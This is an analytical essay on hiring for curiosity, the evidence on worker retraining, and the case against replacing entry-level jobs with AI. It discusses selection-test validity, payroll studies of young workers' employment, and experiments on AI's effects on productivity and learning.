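Hiring for curiosity selects workers without training them. If 100 store managers lose their jobs and a company has 20 places on a course, a good test of learnability will help it find the 20 who are most likely to finish. The other 80 are no better off, and they will keep failing the test if every employer adopts it. The rule can therefore be excellent advice for one company without helping displaced workers as a group.

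Its value to the company depends on how well the tests work. Chamorro-Premuzic, who has spent much of his career in the testing business, calls them "reliable and proven". He has been less consistent about which tests are best. In their 2019 article, he and Frankiewicz call intelligence scores a much better guide to job potential than education. In a 2024 interview with The Week, *Human expert augmented by AI is the best hiring formula*, he said personality tests were better than IQ tests, CVs and past performance, but added that personality and IQ tests mostly complement each other.

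Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the research behind such claims in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. They concluded that hiring tests and other selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed.

Their argument is about a statistical correction. If a company hires only applicants who score above 70 out of 100 on a test, its workers' scores cover a narrower range than the applicants' scores did. The scores therefore explain less of the difference between good and bad workers than they would if the company had hired everybody, so researchers adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards. But many studies tested people who were already in the job and had been hired for other reasons. Their scores had been narrowed very little, so the adjustment made the tests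 look better than they were.

The revised figures suggest that structured interviews may predict job performance best, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions. Other psychologists have objected that the revision involves too many subjective decisions and that it is too early to demote ability tests. The dispute isn't over, but neither side ranks personality tests first. A company can also run a structured interview without buying a test.

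Another reason the 2019 article gave for preferring tests was that they are less tied to class and demography than degrees are. That may be true, but relying on ability tests can also make a staff less diverse, which is a well-known problem. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, explains the conventional view that employers who give these tests less weight can hire a more diverse staff but will predict performance much less accurately. If the tests were never as accurate as psychologists thought, employers lose less accuracy by relying on them less.

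All this research concerns performance in existing jobs. Pre-skilling needs tests that predict performance in jobs nobody has invented yet, and Chamorro-Premuzic concedes that "there's no data on the future".

### What happened to people who retrained

Much of the data on the recent past comes from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main American federal programme for job seekers, which pays for training such as nursing degrees and data analysis courses. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, started with records of 1.6 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023. Most lacked details of people's occupations, leaving 108,215 they could use. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both came from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI, and left the programme in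 the same year.

Trainees from the more exposed occupations later earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, a gain about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed job gained only about $1,040. In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for people from exposed jobs had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed work.

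This is encouraging for retraining, but it suggests preparing people for different jobs from the ones Chamorro-Premuzic names. His examples of new jobs are cybersecurity analyst, digital marketer and AI ethicist, which all involve working with information at a computer. The trainees tended to do better when they moved away from AI.

However, they had earned about $40,000 a year on average, and their most common highly exposed jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, so they weren't typical knowledge workers. Karen Ni, who worked on the study, said in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) that they could have lost their jobs for any reason, and warned against concluding that everyone should take a course. Better-paid people may find it easier to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates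 that, of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million have an above-median capacity to manage a job change.

A bigger doubt is whether the courses caused the gains. People who sign up for months of training may be keener to learn than people who only want help finding a job. Hyman and colleagues could match people on age and education, but not on curiosity. They point out that caseworkers controlled who got training and that the two groups had similar earnings beforehand, which reduces the problem. If keenness explains part of the gain, that part is evidence for Chamorro-Premuzic's belief in learnability and against the effectiveness of the courses.

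Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who is offered a course. David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 American trials in a review published by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, each offer of a place raised earnings by roughly $1,000 a year and cost about $13,000. Hyman and colleagues' first estimate of the gain comes to nearly $6,000 a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some people turn down a place, and much of the larger gain came from years when employers were short of staff. Still, the gap is wide enough to be a reason to trust the smaller figure more when planning for mass layoffs.

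In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) looked at 23 million records from the same federal programme and found that only about 5% involved any training. Among all participants with adequate job records, 45% went back to their old industry. About three-quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but many had enrolled at a low point and might have recovered anyway. Only 39% moved to work with less routine mental activity. Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine the work was, not how well AI can do it, so a less routine job could be more exposed to AI. The most common job after training was driving a heavy truck, at 16%, followed by registered nurse at 5%. Apprenticeships had the best results, but they made up only about 2% of training in 2023–24.

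The programmes most like the ManpowerGroup rule train people for jobs in one industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen low-wage applicants and teach them an occupation and soft skills. Earnings rose by 12 to 34%, mostly because participants got into better-paid industries and occupations. The Anthropic review found that such programmes did several times better than ordinary ones, but that attempts to copy them often failed.

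These trials are encouraging evidence for choosing people carefully and then teaching them a trade. We can't tell from them whether anyone became more curious or empathetic, because the programmes screened applicants first and taught soft skills alongside other skills. For the 80 store managers who fail the learnability test, the most important question is whether training can develop those traits.

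### What Frankiewicz and ManpowerGroup said in 2026

In January 2026, ManpowerGroup's chief executive, Jonas Prising, spoke at Davos about how to avoid "jobless growth", according to TechIntelPro's *ManpowerGroup at Davos 2026* (2026). The company's research found that 72% of employers had trouble finding skilled people, while 55% of workers had received no training in the past year. Yet when ManpowerGroup had earlier asked employers how they were dealing with shortages, the most common answer was training their existing staff, ahead of raising wages (Fortune, 2025). Both findings can be true if most employers train a few people, but the workers' answer is more useful than the employers' for judging how much training takes place.

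Employers are also recruiting for capabilities their current staff lack. In ManpowerGroup's *Global Hiring Outlook Strengthens for Q4 as Workforce Transformation Drives Demand* (2026), nearly two-thirds of employers adding staff were hiring for new capabilities, and only a third were making like-for-like replacements.

In *Manpower President*, a July commentary for Fortune, Frankiewicz (2026) writes that nobody has "a complete playbook" for preparing people. She still puts curiosity among the abilities that technology can't replicate, but she now says people must become "both more technical and more human", which gives technical skill more importance than it had in the pandemic article. She also describes a project with IBM that involved ordinary upskilling for a tool the company had already chosen. The technology could be running as a pilot within weeks, but training people to trust it and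 redesigning their jobs took longer.

Her examples of people in demand include electrical engineers and construction managers, who build the infrastructure that AI runs on. Their technical skills take years to learn and don't become outdated very quickly. Data scientists, whom she and Chamorro-Premuzic had named as a fashionable hire during the pandemic, rose from 152nd to 28th in demand in the two years to July 2026. A company that had dismissed data science as a skill about to become outdated would have faced much more competition when hiring.

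## The case against replacing entry-level jobs with AI

In *The Perils of Using AI to Replace Entry-Level Jobs*, an HBR article from September 2025, Amy Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic (2025) tell companies to redesign junior jobs rather than cut them to save money. Edmondson is a professor of leadership at Harvard Business School who has studied how people learn from failure.

The case against replacing entry-level jobs with AI has four parts. Managers and experts learn their trade by starting in junior roles, so a company that stops hiring juniors will run out of people to promote. Juniors are close to the daily work and have no attachment to old habits, so they notice what is broken and suggest fixes. Young staff also bring energy and other points of view to a culture where established employees would otherwise talk mostly to one another. Finally, a society with many idle young people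 can expect alienation, unrest and even crime.

The article relies most on its argument about future leaders. Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic ask readers to imagine managers who have never handled a customer's complaint or written up the notes of an important meeting. Few people would want to work for one. But the article doesn't consider that a company can also hire managers trained by a competitor.

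The argument that juniors help a company innovate is weaker. They cite Microsoft, which tested early versions of Word and Excel on its own staff, but nothing suggests that the useful feedback came from juniors. They also point out that a company can't expect an edge over its competitors if it gets its ideas from the same AI as they do. That is a good reason to employ people, but not specifically young people. Preventing unrest also gives an individual company little reason to hire, since a bank that takes on 50 extra graduates pays all of their salaries but gets only a tiny part of the benefit from any fall in crime.

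### What juniors would do instead

The redesign has four steps. First, companies should change the tasks. In accounting, AI can reconcile transactions while junior staff look for anomalies, investigate fraud and advise clients. Second, companies should train juniors to question AI's output. Third, they should reorganise the workflow so that AI does the routine part and people define problems and deal with other people, as when consulting firms bring junior consultants into workshops and interviews. Finally, they should treat the job as a way to develop juniors, with some pressure and room to fail while the stakes are low.

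The first step and the last are in tension. Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic want to spare the accountant repetitive work, but they approve of newspapers that send young reporters to tedious community meetings, because persistence comes only with practice. Both positions could be right, but a company would still need some way to tell which dull tasks teach people something, and the two writers don't offer one. Reconciling transactions, for example, may teach accountants what ordinary books look like, and without that knowledge they will struggle to spot fraud.

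Their most detailed example is banking, where they write that most analysts now use generative AI to draft presentations and reports, and that training now includes "red teaming", or attacking work to find its weaknesses. Junior analysts read the AI's draft as a sceptic or competitor would, looking for false assumptions, missing data and gaps in the logic. They explain why the AI might be wrong, then defend their critique to senior colleagues.

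Suppose the draft valuation of a chain of shops is based on sales growing by 6% a year, their average over the past five years. The junior goes through the accounts and finds that the chain bought a rival in the third year. Without the purchase, sales would have grown by only 2% a year, so she says the valuation is too high. A senior banker asks why the chain couldn't buy another rival, and to answer she has to work out how much more it could borrow. She learns to distrust neat figures by checking the draft, and the banker's question teaches her something about the business that wasn't in it.

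This exercise resembles Chamorro-Premuzic's Freud exercise and has the same difficulty. The junior needs to know enough to find 6% suspicious, and earlier analysts learned that by building valuations themselves. The exercise also takes senior colleagues' time. Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic name no bank and report no results, so we can't tell whether the training improves anyone's judgment. They also don't say how many juniors a bank would still need.

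Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, divides a task into asking the right question, doing the work and checking the result. In IMD's *Danger of the diamond* (2026), he says that machines are getting very good at the middle part, while people keep an advantage in the other two. Companies used to hire juniors mostly for the middle part. In a redesigned job, a 22-year-old may have to start with work that previously came after several years of practice.

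Employers do seem to be asking for that. In *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC found entry-level work had changed into something young workers can't get. Among entry-level jobs exposed to AI, those that required skills such as leadership and critical judgment grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while comparable jobs that hadn't adapted shrank by 10%. A company that follows the advice to redesign a junior job can therefore end up with one that no junior worker is qualified to do.

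### From "Don't worry too much" to alarm

Chamorro-Premuzic was much less worried in 2023. He and Akhtar opened their May 2023 HBR article by asking whether AI would ruin graduates' prospects before they had started. "Don't worry too much," they answered, because AI would create more jobs than it replaced. By September 2025, he and Edmondson saw "mounting evidence" that entry-level jobs weren't safe, and warned that without them "millions of young people risk drifting into idleness".

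Both could be true, since AI could add jobs overall while removing entry-level ones. But his readers in 2023 were graduates looking for a first job, and openings that required ten years' experience would not have helped them. He also changed his mind about who should act. In 2023 he expected graduates to protect themselves by developing the right talents, but by 2025 he was asking employers to protect the jobs.

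He and Edmondson don't mention the earlier reassurance in the later article. But a Stanford study of payroll records, whose findings they cite, had come out a few weeks before the article, in August 2025, and gave him a decent reason to change his tone.

Fortune (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten members of the class of 2026 surveyed by the recruitment site Monster were concerned that AI or automation could replace entry-level jobs, up from 64% a year before. Unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6%. Postings on Handshake, a site for entry-level jobs, were 12% below their pre-pandemic level but only 2% below the previous year's.

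### What has happened to junior employment

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the Stanford study to June 2026, using records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

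Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in exposed occupations and 110 in the rest, and 89 is 19% less than 110. That is where the study's main figure of 19% comes from. It measures how far one group has fallen behind the other, not how many jobs have gone. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The first version of the study was known for a figure of 13%, which came from a model that adjusted for changes at each firm.)

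Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has arisen mostly because firms are hiring fewer of them, rather than losing or dismissing more. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to do tasks for them. It is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI more to support their own work.

A newer finding bears on Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic's argument about future leaders. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. If AI is behind both changes, employers are hiring more experienced workers while offering fewer of the jobs in which people gain experience.

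In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize their update and stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. It also shrinks when they account for education. This is hard to interpret, because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that formal education provides, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect.

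Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish surveys about chatbots to official data on pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported being more productive. Yet the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The result also held for early-career jobs. Young people who never got a job wouldn't appear in the data on workers, but a hiring freeze should still reduce a workplace's total hours, and the study found no such reduction. Because it compared those who adopted chatbots with those who didn't, it could have missed a slowdown that affected both.

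Researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale also found little disruption, reporting through Brookings that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the payroll study, in which employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so their numbers could fall substantially without changing the national figures much.

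*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report on white-collar workers of all ages. In it, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers haven't lost jobs but are "not being hired in the first place".

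The 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, whereas the fall of 700,000 is a change in actual employment. Neither number separates AI's effect from other causes, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. Their figure for junior jobs is more modest. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

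RAISE US, a non-profit with more than $500 million for education and training, also has an interest in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the organisation's main partners. Because RAISE US helps workers adapt to AI, it has some reason to find that they need help, although its partners in the AI industry have less reason to want AI blamed.

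The payroll study supports Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic's claim that young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind. Their suggestion that employers are already cutting large numbers of entry-level jobs because of AI is less well supported.

### The study in *Science*

Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic support their advice about critical thinking with a study in *Science*. They say it found that generative AI can raise output by as much as 40% in text-based tasks, but that novices who accept its suggestions uncritically do worse than those who reason for themselves. They don't name the study, but the journal, subject and number match Noy and Zhang's 2023 paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

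Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, they let a randomly chosen half of the participants use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%.

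The 40% figure measures time saved. Someone who needs 40% less time for each report can write about 67% more reports in a day, so the article understates the gain on these tasks.

The experiment does not support the second half of the claim. A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Most of the others edited it, but usually for only a few minutes, and people who spent longer on the text after pasting it in did not get better grades. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. The participants were also not novices, though those who wrote worst on the first task gained the most from the tool.

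Uncritical use of ChatGPT can still be risky. Noy and Zhang chose short, fairly generic tasks that didn't require precise facts, so participants had little to lose by trusting it too much. A junior employee who sends a client an invented sales figure could face serious consequences. Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic's warning is sensible for that kind of work, but they need a different study to support it.

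Research in a real workplace also found the largest gains among beginners. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best ones gained a little speed and lost a little quality. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still did better than before it arrived, which suggests they had learned from it.

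Other experiments have found the opposite effect on learning. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), gave some Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot for their maths practice. These students solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who used the assistant to understand the code tended to do better than those who had it write everything.

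The support agents saw examples of good replies and had to decide at once whether to send them to a customer, whereas the students could copy an answer and move on. If that explains the difference, the bank exercise is well designed, because a junior who has to defend her critique can't just copy it from the machine. These experiments also give Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic a better argument than the one they took from *Science*. AI may improve a beginner's work today while leaving her less able to do it alone, and her employer will notice only the improvement.

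### Who pays for the training

Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic call it "dangerously short-sighted" to cut entry-level jobs simply to save money. But an employer could consider the long-term effects and still decide to cut them, as an invented example shows.

Suppose it costs a company $60,000 to train a junior, after counting the useful work she does in the meantime. Once trained, she brings in $150,000 more than her employer pays her, so training her produces a net gain of $90,000. But if 65% of trained juniors leave for other companies, the company that trained her can expect only 35% of the $150,000, or $52,500. It loses $7,500 per junior on average, so it stops hiring juniors and tries to recruit trained people from its competitors. Its competitors have the same incentive, and if they all stop training juniors, there will soon be nobody to recruit.

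AI can push a company into this position even if its managers value experience as much as ever. Suppose juniors used to do another $30,000 of routine work while they learned. Training one then cost only $30,000, and the company gained $22,500 despite the departures. Once AI does that work for almost nothing, training a junior costs the company the full $60,000.

The article doesn't address this problem directly, because it doesn't discuss trained staff who leave. It calls entry-level jobs "investments in the future of leadership, innovation, culture, and society itself", which is true in the example but doesn't help a company that pays for the training and loses the returns. The redesign might help. If a junior who no longer writes routine reports can do an extra $10,000 of useful work with clients, the cost of training her falls to $50,000 and hiring her becomes worthwhile again. Exercises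 that take up senior bankers' afternoons would raise the cost again.

Brynjolfsson's partial answer in the IMD article is that young people become loyal to an employer whose mission they believe in. In the example, a company that reduced departures from 65% to 55% could expect $67,500 and would keep training. A general shortage of experienced staff might also make training profitable by raising their value, but the shortage would take years to develop, and the experienced staff would probably take much of that extra value as higher pay.

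A subsidy of $10,000 for each junior would solve the problem in the example more reliably than an appeal to employers, and would cost far less than the $90,000 gain. Edmondson and Chamorro-Premuzic come close to suggesting this when they call protecting entry-level jobs a civic responsibility as well as a corporate one, but they address companies throughout and don't propose that governments pay for any of it.

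A more optimistic reply is that juniors could be worth hiring for what they can do now. Nagle (2025) argues in *Our research shows it's a profound strategic error to cut entry-level jobs* that these workers are likely to get the best results from AI. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *'An exponentially bad move'*, found that some young workers were using their experience with AI to get ahead of senior colleagues. If a junior with an AI assistant covers her own costs within months, her employer recovers what it spent on her even if she later leaves. The gains that weaker writers and newer support agents made with AI also support this argument. But the same gains might persuade an employer that three juniors can now do the work of five, and up to June 2026 the firms in the payroll study were hiring fewer young people into the most exposed occupations.
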